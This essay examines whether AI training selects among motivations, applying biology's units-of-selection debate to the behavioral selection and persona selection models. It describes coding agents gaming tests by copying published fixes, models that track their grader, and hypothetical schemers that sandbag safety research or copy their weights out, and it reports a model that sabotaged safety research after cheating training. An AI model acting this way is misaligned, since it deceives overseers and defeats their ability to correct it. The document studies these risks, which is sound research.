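# Units of Selection and the Motivations of Trained AI Models

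## Gradient training, motivations and the question of selection

In evolutionary biology, a unit of selection is the kind of thing natural selection acts on, such as a gene, an organism or perhaps a whole group. Biologists and philosophers have disagreed for decades about which of these count as units of selection and, in part, about what the term means. People who try to predict how artificial intelligence will behave have borrowed the vocabulary. They often argue that training "selects for" some motivations in an AI model over others, such as wanting a high score over wanting to help. This treats a motivation inside a single network somewhat as a biologist treats an animal in a herd. Whether a motivation can be selected in this way depends on what training does to a network.

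### How training changes a network

The models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training, rather than a programmer, sets their values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers first train the network on enormous quantities of text and other data (pre-training) and then refine it for particular uses (post-training). The model's capabilities, and any motivations it may have, depend on the resulting weights.

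Gradient descent is the method that sets them. The training program runs the network on some examples, scores the result, and works out for each weight which way, and how steeply, the score would move if that weight alone changed slightly. This list of slopes, one per weight, is the gradient. The program then changes every weight at once, each by a small amount in proportion to its slope, in the direction that improves the score. One such change is an update, and a long training run makes many thousands of them. If $\theta$ stands for the whole list of weights and $J(\theta)$ for the score, an update is

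$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\theta),$$

where $\nabla_\theta J$ is the gradient and $\alpha$, the learning rate, is a small number that fixes the size of the step. (The word "descent" comes from the habit of measuring error, which should go down. With a score that should go up, the same step is a climb.) The formula has a term for each weight and no term for a skill, a motivation or any other larger part of the network.

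In pre-training on text there is a right answer to compare with, namely the next word of the actual text. A task such as repairing a program often has no single right answer, and there developers use reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, some process scores it (the score is the reward), and the update makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the core of the method as

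$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives output $a$ in situation $s$. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make that output more likely, and $\Psi$ is a score for how good the output was. The update makes the output more likely if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

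In practice "how good" usually means "how much better than the model's other attempts". *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a pair of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes batches of 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, about 25,000 attempts in all. The training program subtracts the average reward of the 16 attempts from each attempt's reward, and the difference, called the advantage, serves as $\Psi$. If 4 of the 16 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Xiaomi's developers add refinements, such as extra penalties for malformed commands, but in the basic scheme every word of an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a decisive step or an irrelevant one.

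The claim that training changes every weight at once needs a qualification. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that only about 5 to 30 per cent of the weights had changed, counting a difference of up to 0.00001 as no change. The changed weights were scattered through nearly every layer. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes this largely to rounding. About 99 per cent of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, but the usual low-precision number format cannot record a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight's size, and most steps in reinforcement learning are smaller than that. If the training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights,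 small changes can add up in that copy until they are large enough to register in the low-precision weights.

So the signal reaches almost the whole network, but only a minority of the parameters visibly change. There is little reason to think that a particular drive is located in that minority, because Mukherjee and colleagues identified it only by which parameters had changed, and it is spread through almost every part of the network.

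### Behaviour and the motivation behind it

A behaviour is something the model does, such as writing a sentence or running a command. A motivation, or drive, is a pattern of computation in the network that favours actions it represents as leading to some outcome. This definition follows Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), whose *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* sets out the view that training selects among motivations. A motivation need not be conscious or long-term, so a tendency to favour code in which every opening bracket has a closing one would qualify. A network may have several motivations at once, with different degrees of influence. A motivation's influence is how much the model's actions would change if it were removed.

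Training rewards behaviour, so two motivations that lead to the same behaviour earn the same reward. In a well-known case, developers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level in training, and the agent learned to run right. The problem did not show in its scores until researchers moved the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) starts from this case and goes on to a harder one, in which the model tracks the grader, the process that scores its outputs.

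A training-gaming drive is a motivation to do what training rewards in order to be rewarded, kept or deployed, whatever the developers intended. The drive is defined by this motive, so a high score is not enough to establish it. An old boat-racing program learned to circle endlessly and hit targets for points without finishing the race, but it had no notion of a grader, so Højmark and colleagues do not count it as seeking reward in their sense. A model with a training-gaming drive may also behave impeccably for as long as good behaviour is rewarded. The drive may aim at reward itself or at a more distant goal that reward protects, such as getting through training unmodified. Both aims lead to much the same behaviour when the grader works.

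Since the behaviour reveals so little, Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed the model's beliefs instead. They duplicated a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) of OpenAI's o3 model. They trained one duplicate on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents with the preferences swapped. They then gave both duplicates a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise. With a late checkpoint, the first duplicate broke the promise 87 per cent of the time and the second 9 per cent. With an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

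This was one reinforcement learning run, without safety training, on one family of models, and the invented documents may have changed more than the model's beliefs. Still, the gap between 87 and 9 is much wider than the gap between 40 and 24, which strongly suggests that the model became more responsive to its grader as training went on. The percentages don't show whether training gave an existing drive more influence or created a new one.

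### A coding agent with two drives

Suppose a coding agent, a model that can run commands and edit files, receives a bug report and a copy of the faulty program. It works until it submits a repair. Tests then run on the repaired code, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. Suppose also that the agent's network contains two drives. The intended-task drive favours actions that the agent represents as leading to a genuine repair, made the way the developers meant. The training-gaming drive favours actions that the agent represents as leading to the reward, by any means.

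Tests of this kind check only the final code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several ways to pass them without doing the work, including retrieving the original fix, altering the tests and tailoring the code to the visible tests. *MiMo-V2.6* documents real cases. One agent, asked to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest, installed a newer release and read its source code. Another, working on the plotting library Matplotlib, downloaded the latest version and looked up the relevant file.

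Such cases don't establish an agent's motive. An agent may take a forbidden shortcut because it is seeking the reward, or because it slightly misunderstands the job. In the quoted reasoning, the pytest agent only proposes to check whether a more recent fix exists, which many human programmers would do first.

To illustrate how an update affects the shortcut, suppose a model makes 16 attempts to fix one bug. In 4 attempts it copies a published fix, and all 4 pass. In the other 12 it tries an honest repair, and 3 of those pass.

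| Kind of attempt | Number | Advantage of each, if copying earns 1 | Advantage of each, if copying earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied fix | 4 | +0.5625 | −0.1875 |
| Honest repair that passes | 3 | +0.5625 | +0.8125 |
| Honest repair that fails | 9 | −0.4375 | −0.1875 |

When copying is rewarded, the update encourages a copied fix exactly as much as a successful honest repair. But the total is 2.25 above zero for the copies and 2.25 below zero for the honest attempts, so the update pushes the model towards copying. When developers catch the copying and score it zero, as Xiaomi's developers did with confirmed cases, the total for the honest attempts is 0.75 above zero.

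Xiaomi's developers also removed leaked solutions from the practice environments, and confirmed cases of cheating stayed below 2 per cent of attempts throughout the final run. They succeeded in limiting the behaviour, but this is much weaker evidence about the drives. If an agent expects cheating to fail, the training-gaming drive would also favour the honest repair, which would earn the same reward.

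### Choosing between drives or making them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) introduces natural selection with the example of a herd of deer. Faster deer escape predators more often and so leave more offspring on average. Their offspring tend to be fast too, so the herd's average speed rises over generations. The unit of selection is at least the individual deer, and the property under selection is its speed. The example has the three ingredients that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: variation, differences in fitness that depend on it, and heritability. The average can rise without any individual deer becoming faster, because it depends on which deer leave descendants. If the herd sped up only because every deer grew stronger legs through exercise, selection would have played no part in the change.

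The coding agent's training may resemble the case of the fast and slow deer. On this account, pre-training gives the network some version of both drives before reinforcement learning begins. Updates then shift influence between the drives according to which one's actions earn reward, while each drive stays more or less the same, as the fast and slow deer do.

On the other account, the network starts with neither drive. It has a habit of reading error messages, a habit of looking things up, and some knowledge of how people mark tests. Each update changes the weights that produce these. After enough updates the network has something that can be called a drive, and further updates may change what that drive is for. An inclination towards honest repairs might turn into an inclination towards passing tests without one drive having outcompeted another. Both accounts could also be partly right,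 with training first building drives and later selecting among them. The table above is consistent with all of these accounts, since it counts attempts and doesn't measure drives.

If drives are units of selection, forecasting is fairly simple. One can compare how much reward each drive's actions would receive and predict that the drive with more will win, without following each training update. The training-gaming drive does as well as its rival on bugs where an honest repair is the best way to pass the tests. It does better where a shortcut works, provided the agent can find the shortcut and use it without being caught. So one should expect it to win if shortcuts can pass some of the tests and training is long enough. If the tests are perfect, the two drives may tie, in which case one can't predict which will win by comparing their fitness.

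If training makes and remakes drives, that comparison leaves out much of what decides the outcome, and the network's starting point and the order of events matter more. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an AI that is penalised a few times early in training for a particular cheat and never tries it again, although a subtler version would have earned more reward. Because the AI never tries the subtler version, no update can reinforce it. Mallen and Shlegeris consider strong dependence on history "somewhat plausible" and grant that, if it holds, their model will not help much in predicting motivations. The contrast with natural selection is partly one of degree, because natural selection also depends on history and cannot favour a faster deer if none is ever born.

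The difference matters in practice to developers. Suppose a team discovers halfway through a run that agents can copy published fixes, and closes the leak. If the two drives persist and compete, the intended-task drive is still present and should grow stronger wherever its rival leads the agent to try copying and fail. If the first half of the run instead turned the agent's whole approach to bugs into a search for leaks, the agent will keep searching for others after one is closed, and the team would have done better to focus on the early weeks and the state of the network before reinforcement learning began. Xiaomi's developers addressed both possibilities. They trained MiMo before reinforcement learning on examples in which it catches and corrects its own cheating, and they continued to audit attempts and close leaks during reinforcement learning.

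## The claim that training selects among motivations

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025) gives the fullest statement of the idea that drives persist through training and compete for influence. By its own account, the paper mostly repackages existing ideas. People disagree about whether AIs will come to be motivated by reward, some distant goal, or a loose bundle of habits, but they tend to give the same argument, that an AI with the motivation in question would score well in training, so training will tend to produce it. Mallen and Shlegeris spell out this argument and ask which motivations it favours.

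### From reward to influence

The argument needs four premises:

1. A model's actions come from many patterns of computation in its network. Some of these are motivations, and some have more influence than others.
2. The patterns favour different actions, which earn different rewards.
3. When an action earns a high reward, the update increases the influence of the patterns that favoured it.
4. Training goes on long enough, over enough tasks, for these increases to add up.

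If all this is true, the patterns with the most influence at the end of training should mostly be ones whose behaviour led to their own reinforcement. Mallen and Shlegeris call such patterns "fit", as a biologist would.

The premise that a network contains many patterns is easy to accept, since a pattern can be as modest as a tendency to grab litter whenever it appears in the middle of the camera's view. Rewards also plainly differ wherever a shortcut beats honest work. The claim depends mostly on the premise about updates, which a good mechanical argument supports. If a drive pushed the coding agent towards copying a published fix and the copy earned a reward, the weights the drive acted through have steep slopes, so the update changes them most, in the direction that strengthens the drive. The training program doesn't have to identify the drive. A single rewarded attempt also strengthens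 patterns that had no part in the success, but over thousands of attempts those patterns appear in failures about as often, so the effects roughly cancel.

But an update can make an action more likely without strengthening any motivation that favoured it. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an agent that wants to do what its developers want and is given a faulty test, which passes only if the agent writes the expected answer directly into the code. The agent declines and loses reward. Further training might give it a desire to pass faulty tests. Or training might change its behaviour by teaching it, wrongly, that developers like answers written into the code, while leaving the strength of its motivations unchanged. The two resulting agents would behave alike until someone convinced them that the developers don't want this, and then the misinformed one should stop.

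### Influence as the effect of removal

To put a number on a pattern's influence, Mallen and Shlegeris suggest removing it, by setting certain weights to zero or by erasing one component of the network's internal activity, and measuring how far the probabilities of the model's actions shift. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the intact model's probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi_{-}(a \mid s)$ is the probability after the removal, the pattern's influence in that situation is

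$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{-} \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \pi_{-}(a \mid s)\, \log \frac{\pi_{-}(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each action, one takes the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. One then averages these logarithms, weighting each action by its probability in the altered model. The result is zero if the removal leaves the probabilities unchanged and grows as they move further from the originals.

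Suppose the coding agent copies a published fix 40 per cent of the time and otherwise attempts an honest repair. With the training-gaming drive removed, it copies 10 per cent of the time. The drive's influence is then $0.1 \log(0.1/0.4) + 0.9 \log(0.9/0.6)$, or about 0.23. If the intact agent copies 80 per cent of the time after more training, and still copies 10 per cent of the time without the drive, the influence is about 1.15. In Mallen and Shlegeris's sense, a pattern is selected when its influence rises in this way, and a highly influential pattern is one that matters across many situations.

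The measure can mislead when drives agree. If the tests are perfect, both of the agent's drives may favour an honest repair, and removing either leaves the other to produce it. Each would then have an influence near zero, though together they account for the whole behaviour. One could become much stronger or weaker without changing the measure until the drives conflicted. It is also unclear what to remove. Mallen and Shlegeris offer their two methods only as illustrations and say that neither clearly corresponds to anything meaningful.

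### The coding agent's causal graph

To find out which motivations are fit, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, a second network that rates outputs. In outline, the graph runs:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-run consequences

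Deployment is the period when the model does useful work, inside the company or for customers. One places a candidate motivation on the graph according to its aim, then asks how much an agent with that aim would do to give the motivation influence in deployment. An agent that only wants to pass the correct tests does fairly well, but it would do better if it also passed the faulty tests and flattered the reward model.

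A drive's fitness can depend on what the agent is able to do as well as on its aims. Suppose an agent has a drive to raise the reward recorded in the log files. If it can edit the logs, it will, but this doesn't make the drive fitter, because training uses the actual reward. If it can't edit the logs, its best option is to pass the tests, which raises both the actual and the recorded reward, so the drive becomes fit.

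Three kinds of motivation come out as maximally fit.

Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or want something just before it in the causal chain, such as reward. A reward-seeker and an influence-seeker behave differently when reward and influence conflict. For example, developers can credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts even though it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency out, while an influence-seeker declines to keep its motivations hidden.

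Schemers want something beyond deployment. The standard example is a drive to maximize the number of paperclips in the world in the long run. An agent with this drive needs reward during training to gain influence in deployment, which it needs to gain power later. In practice, schemers may fall short of maximal fitness. They might risk losing their place in deployment by copying their weights out of the company's control or deliberately underperforming at safety research, and they can get caught when they mistake a test for a real opportunity.

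Kludges are mixtures of narrower motivations that together produce well-rewarded behaviour. An agent might want tests to pass, including faulty ones, and also want its explanations to please, without thinking about reward. Some parts of a kludge may be active only in certain situations. Mallen and Shlegeris doubt that kludges will become very fragmented, because narrow habits do badly in a new kind of task, where an agent that already tries to work out what earns reward has an advantage. But if developers use only a few scoring methods, one habit per method might be enough.

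Fitness-seekers and schemers both have a training-gaming drive in this report's sense, but kludges don't necessarily have one. All three can behave identically in training, so predictions about deployment depend on which one training produces. The intended-task drive is on the list only if the reward is flawless, though Mallen and Shlegeris count a shortfall in fitness against a motivation without ruling it out. A few unintended habits could make up for that shortfall, and few models are trained enough for their behaviour to become optimal anyway.

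### Implicit priors

Several motivations tie for the highest fitness, so fitness alone can't determine which one a model will have. Mallen and Shlegeris call everything else that affects the outcome "implicit priors". The term comes from Bayesian statistics, in which one starts with prior odds between two hypotheses and multiplies them by how much better one of them predicts the evidence. Here the network and its pre-training set the starting odds, and selection supplies the multiplier. Suppose an intended-task drive starts out 99 times as likely as a training-gaming drive to dominate, and the rewards favour the training-gaming drive by 10 to 1. The intended-task drive is still more likely to dominate, by about 10 to 1.

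Pre-training is the most obvious prior. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without adopting cheats that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. A prior towards simplicity would help fitness-seekers and schemers if a single general aim takes fewer weights to represent than a long list of habits, as it might. Schemers might also be likely because so many long-term goals lead to scheming. One reader objected that counting goals shows nothing without an account of which ones a network tends to learn. This seems right, since we can't infer much from the number of conceivable goals about how easily gradient descent reaches any of them. A prior towards speed works against schemers, because an agent that just wants reward can skip the reasoning that connects reward to a long-term goal such as making paperclips. It favours habits most, since they are quicker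 still.

Mallen and Shlegeris point out that the comparison with Bayesian updating is loose in one respect. Enough selection will eventually swamp the effects of pre-training, but it won't swamp every prior. Their example is a schemer that never has occasion in training to do anything except seek reward. The unused part of its motivation may fade until it wants reward for its own sake. This is odd in a model of selection, because one motivation has turned into another without a rival displacing it, as if a slow deer had become a fast one.

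### What the model leaves out

Mallen and Shlegeris say that they use motivations only to predict a model's outputs from its inputs, and that they are not claiming the network has any "motivation"-shaped mechanism. They add that one can describe any AI this way, by crediting it in each situation with a desire to do exactly what it does. That flexibility lets them treat habits and long-term goals in one framework, but it is hard to reconcile with their definition of influence. If a motivation is just a convenient description, there may be nothing in the network to remove, and it is unclear what gains influence from one update to the next. The claim that training selects among motivations holds only if at least some of them are real parts of the network.

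Strong dependence on history would be a serious problem for the model because its graph depicts a single training episode as typical of the whole run. If each update depends heavily on the patterns already present, no episode is typical, and one would have to trace an extremely long chain of causes.

When the behavioral selection model appeared, a reader, Oliver Habryka, objected that it leaves out reflection, through which a capable AI may revise its own motivations. In May 2026 Mallen agreed and conceded that reflection and deliberation might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. He compared AIs with people, who get much of their motivation from culture rather than from what was selected in their distant ancestors. AIs that share memories and talk to one another at length could likewise acquire motivations after training that no reward favoured. The model is therefore most useful for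 AIs that do not yet reflect or share ideas this much.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, puts part of the argument into equations. It starts from the point that even endless reinforcement learning need not produce a reward-seeker, because a model could in principle memorise a good action for every training task without ever representing reward. It therefore examines when training should favour reasoning about reward over skills unrelated to it.

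Suppose one can sort every attempt at a task into those in which the model reasons about how to get reward and those in which it doesn't. Let $p$ be the share of the first sort, $r$ the average reward they earn and $\ell$ the average reward of the rest. The expected reward is then

$$R = p\,r + (1-p)\,\ell.$$

Training can raise $R$ in three ways, and the slopes show how much each one pays:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial p} = r - \ell, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial r} = p, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial \ell} = 1 - p.$$

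Reasoning about reward becomes more common as long as it earns more reward than the alternative, meaning the "skill gap" $r - \ell$ is positive. Each approach also improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. If the model starts out reasoning about reward 1% of the time ($p = 0.01$), its ordinary skills get 99 times as much practice. They may catch up before reward-seeking has spread, and once the gap closes, $p$ stops rising.

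An approach's learnability is how quickly it improves with practice. Reward-seeking can win on a single task because it starts with an advantage and the ordinary skill improves too slowly to catch up. It can also win without a starting advantage if it improves so fast that it soon pulls ahead. The behavioral selection model did not account for motivations that succeed in this second way.

With many tasks, what the model learns on one carries over to others. The post's main result is that more varied tasks make reward-seeking more likely to dominate when it starts with an advantage and carries over well, while ordinary skills hardly carry over. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking raises the number of tasks needed for it to dominate by about the same factor. Simulations with up to 10,000 tasks that differed from one another gave the same kind of relation, provided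 that reward-seeking helped on average and carried over at least as well as the ordinary skills.

The conclusion depends heavily on those provisos, and the post acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic. The equations assume that getting better at a task doesn't make the model any better at that task when it is thinking about reward. They also assume that both approaches can reach a perfect score and that the benefits of practice on different tasks add up. One reader noted that arithmetic, like reward-seeking, carries over to many tasks. The post proposes testing the equations on small language models in which researchers can set the skill gap and the starting probability.

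Højmark and colleagues reason similarly about the rise they found in o3. They argue that tracking the grader is a general strategy that scores well in many environments, so more training should make models rely on it more. However, their checkpoints come from a single run, so the effect of varied tasks can't be separated from that of longer training. The model's starting point may matter as much as either. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, strategies that a model happens to explore early gain a growing advantage, and the final solution can depend on which strategies those were.

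The toy model has to be read with care as support for selection, because it assumes the point in dispute, that reward-seeking is one thing that stays recognisably the same while its share grows. Even in this model, selection explains only some of the changes. The share $p$ changes as the make-up of a herd does, but $r$ and $\ell$ rise because the skills themselves improve, more like deer getting stronger through exercise.

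### Selection among whole characters

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work on AI safety at Claude's developer, Anthropic, suggest that training selects among characters, which are larger units than drives. They argue that to predict the next word of a novel or a forum quarrel, a network has to model the people in it, including what they believe and want. Pre-training thus leaves the network able to simulate many characters, or personas. When somebody uses a chatbot, the network is in effect continuing a script by writing the lines of a character called the Assistant.

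At first the network has only a spread of guesses about who the Assistant is. It might be helpful, rude or manipulative. In the formal statement of *The persona selection model*, post-training examples then serve as evidence. If training encourages the output $y$ in response to the input $x$, each hypothesis $h$ about the Assistant gains or loses according to how well it predicts that response, as in Bayes' rule:

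$$P(h \mid x, y) \propto P(h)\,P(y \mid x, h).$$

Mallen and Shlegeris also compare training to Bayesian updating, but a drive gains influence because the actions it favours earn reward, whereas a character gains influence because a character of that sort would have done what training encouraged. All the character's other traits come with it.

The behavioral selection model and the persona model differ on what happens when the coding agent earns a reward for cheating. On the behavioral selection model, whatever favoured the cheating gets stronger. On the persona model, the network also learns something about who the Assistant is, and people who cheat at work tend to have other faults. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination.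 The desire for world domination went away when the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training. On the persona model, this is because someone who cheats on request is only following instructions.

Mallen and Shlegeris can explain why asking a model to cheat helps. When the model is asked to cheat, a drive to follow instructions no longer reduces its reward. They have more difficulty explaining why cheating spreads to sabotage, which earned no reward in the coding tasks. They could attribute the spread to a prior left by pre-training, but the persona model describes what that prior contains and predicts the spread in advance.

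Some evidence also comes from inside networks. Marks and colleagues cite work on OpenAI's GPT-4o in which narrow training had made the model misbehave broadly. One pattern of internal activity controlled the misbehaviour more strongly than any other, and the same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. The training seems to have amplified a pattern that already existed. However, Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may find patterns left over from pre-training easier to interpret than new ones. If so, the known examples would make reuse look more common than it is.

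A persona could also supply a schemer with a ready-made goal. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips. It is hard to see what in its post-training could have rewarded that, but stories and essays about dangerous AIs often mention paperclips.

Despite its name, the persona selection model involves a good deal of reshaping. Marks and colleagues say that post-training "elicits and refines" the Assistant, and they compare this to how evolution adapted one ancestral forelimb to different uses in different vertebrates. They also allow that a network could have aims that belong to none of its characters. For example, a network trained to hold users' attention might learn to switch between personas until one succeeds. The network would then pursue attention even if none of the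 personas cared about it.

Goal-directed behaviour also need not come from pre-training. Networks that began with random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, with no human games to imitate. Marks and colleagues therefore expect that much heavier post-training could produce motivations unlike those of any character learned in pre-training, though they had not noticed their model's predictions getting worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

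## Lewontin's three conditions applied to motivations

The behavioral selection model and the persona model both describe training as a kind of selection. Biologists have a short test for natural selection, and it applies to more than living things. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, set out three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ in their bodies or behaviour (variation).
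2. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
3. Parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who also contribute more (fitness is heritable).

A population will evolve as long as all three conditions hold. The conditions don't require genes, and Lewontin pointed out that cultural inheritance would work just as well. They don't require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster still becomes a larger share of the total. Molecules can also meet the conditions. Lewontin described experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues mixed RNA with a copying enzyme and raw materials. When they added a chemical that interferes with copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0.

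Another of Lewontin's examples is closer to a neural network, because the selection happens inside one body. In Macfarlane Burnet's theory of immunity, the body contains many types of cell, each making a single kind of antibody. An invading substance reacts with the cells whose antibody happens to fit, and those cells multiply. The body only makes more of the cells that were already producing the right antibody, though it seems to have learned to produce it. The theory requires about 10,000 types of cell to exist in advance, and Lewontin noted that this raises the question of where they come from. Anyone who thinks that training selects among drives similarly has to explain where the drives come from.

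### Why Lewontin changed the wording

Lewontin's third condition originally required fitness to be heritable. In a 1980 essay he required instead that the varying traits be partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes a case of evolution that the old condition wrongly excludes. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable, but in the next generation height makes no difference to the number of offspring. Average height still goes up, even though fitness was not heritable.

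The same thing can happen in training. Suppose a training-gaming drive gains influence by finding published fixes, and the developers then block access to them. The drive loses its advantage, so its fitness doesn't carry over. If the drive itself carries over, it keeps the influence it gained, and this is selection under the later wording.

Lewontin had a reason for the old wording, though. Suppose one gene with two versions controls height. Animals with two copies of one version are tall, those with two copies of the other are short, and those with one of each are medium and have the most offspring. When two medium animals mate, about a quarter of their offspring are tall and a quarter short. The population can then settle into a mix of heights that stays the same, even though height runs in families and some heights are fitter than others. The later wording wrongly predicts change here,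 while the 1970 wording correctly predicts none, because the medium parents don't pass on their high fitness.

### Recipes, summaries and degrees

Godfrey-Smith thinks such trouble is bound to arise because people want to use the conditions both as a recipe, from which change will follow, and as a summary of which past changes count as evolution by natural selection. A simple recipe will miss some real cases, and a summary that covers every case won't predict much.

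A population can meet all three conditions without changing. Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* gives an example with two large and two small animals that reproduce asexually. One large animal has two large offspring and the other has one small one, while one small animal has one small offspring and the other has none. Size varies, large animals have more offspring, and offspring tend to resemble their parents. But the next generation again has two large animals and two small ones, because a bias towards smallness in inheritance exactly cancels the advantage of being large.

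Godfrey-Smith summarizes evolution by natural selection as change in a population due to inherited variation that causes different rates of reproduction. Because the variation must cause the difference, chance associations don't count. If tall people happen to have more children for reasons unrelated to height, average height may rise, but selection on height isn't responsible. The variation need not be random. New variants may even tend to be useful, though selection then explains less of the result. This matters for neural networks because pre-training leaves them with a far from random collection of habits.

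A developer needs a recipe to forecast which drive will become dominant, but a summary is enough to ask whether selection was responsible for a drive the model already has.

The answer also need not be a plain yes or no. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, defines a Darwinian population as a collection of things with the capacity to evolve by natural selection, and allows for degrees. Paradigm cases can evolve new and useful structures, while marginal ones have only some of the relevant features. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, lists five of these features, each a matter of degree:

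- how faithfully members pass on their traits
- how much they vary
- how far they compete, so that one member's success reduces another's
- how smoothly fitness changes when a trait changes a little
- how much success depends on a member's own traits rather than on circumstances, such as a lightning strike

A low score on any of these can be a serious problem. If inheritance is too unfaithful, each generation loses what selection gained in the one before. Godfrey-Smith grants that these features are hard to measure. He treats the scores as an aid to thinking and allows that they may never be more precise than "high" or "low". Scores for a neural network could not be much more precise either. O'Connor objects that even such rough scores can hide too much. A population in which fitness changes fairly smoothly everywhere could get the same average smoothness score as one in which half the possible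 changes have no effect on fitness and the other half have a drastic effect.

### What the population might be

The members of a herd are obvious, but in training at least three collections might correspond to the herd: the outputs a model produces for one prompt, the drives inside one network, and the checkpoints or finished models among which developers choose. These collections differ considerably in how well they meet Lewontin's conditions.

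| Candidate | Variation | Differences in reward or survival | Heritability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs for one prompt | Plentiful | Clear and directly measured | Loose, since no output has a definite parent | Marginal case |
| Drives in one network | Limited to what the model tries | Only where drives favour different actions | Uncertain over a long run | Possible, but needs showing in each case |
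| Checkpoints or models | A few candidates | Developers keep some and drop others | Exact for copies, weaker after retraining | Literal selection, if the chosen model has successors |

Outputs look promising at first. The 16 attempts at one of Xiaomi's prompts differ, and each gets a reward. They also compete, since a success is worth 0.75 when 4 of the 16 succeed but only 0.25 when 12 do. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) argues that this kind of competition is a core attribute of populations that undergo selection in the full sense. But fitness changes abruptly, since one wrong character can make a passing repair fail.

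The inheritance condition is difficult to apply. As Godfrey-Smith notes, to assess heritability or fitness we must know what is the parent of what. The 16 attempts are gone after the update, and the model's next attempts come from weights changed by all 16 and by the attempts at every other prompt in the batch. Failed attempts contribute too, by making the model less likely to repeat them.

Drawing on Godfrey-Smith's book, Abrantes reports in *Culture and Transitions in Individuality* that a population of behaviours can sustain a Darwinian process when people copy their most successful neighbour, but not when they copy whatever is most common. The new behaviour has a definite parent only when they copy a single neighbour. Gradient descent responds to success, but like copying the crowd, it gives the new behaviour no particular parent.

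Later outputs resemble the successful ones more than the failures, so outputs have a loose form of inheritance and are a marginal Darwinian population. We can infer little about motivations from this, because either drive may produce an honest repair.

### A drive has to be tried

Drives are harder to count than outputs. O'Connor mentions Godfrey-Smith's example of a grove of quaking aspens, in which each "tree" grows from a shared root system and the whole grove is arguably one individual. Two drives that use many of the same weights may be no easier to separate. Even if we can tell them apart, both have to show up in training, not just exist in the network, for selection to act on them.

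Training cannot reward a drive that never affects the model's outputs, however well the drive would have done, just as it cannot reward a cheat that the model never tries. If a training-gaming drive leads the agent to look for a leak in one attempt out of 100,000, a batch of about 25,000 attempts has roughly a 22 per cent chance of containing such an attempt, and ten batches have a 92 per cent chance. If the drive shows itself only once in a billion attempts, even a thousand batches have only a 2.5 per cent chance. The training run may well end before the drive has been rewarded once, and for the same reason the developers will probably never have penalised it.

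Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, divide this trying-out, or exploration, into two kinds. A model explores actions, meaning what it does, and motivations, meaning why it does it and how it sees itself while doing it. By motivations they mean fairly general features of the character the model is playing, which is narrower than Mallen and Shlegeris's usage. Rewards constrain motivations much less than they constrain actions. In a negotiation game, for instance, honest collaboration, flattery and quiet coercion might all close the same deal on similar terms, so whichever one the model happens to try would earn the reward.

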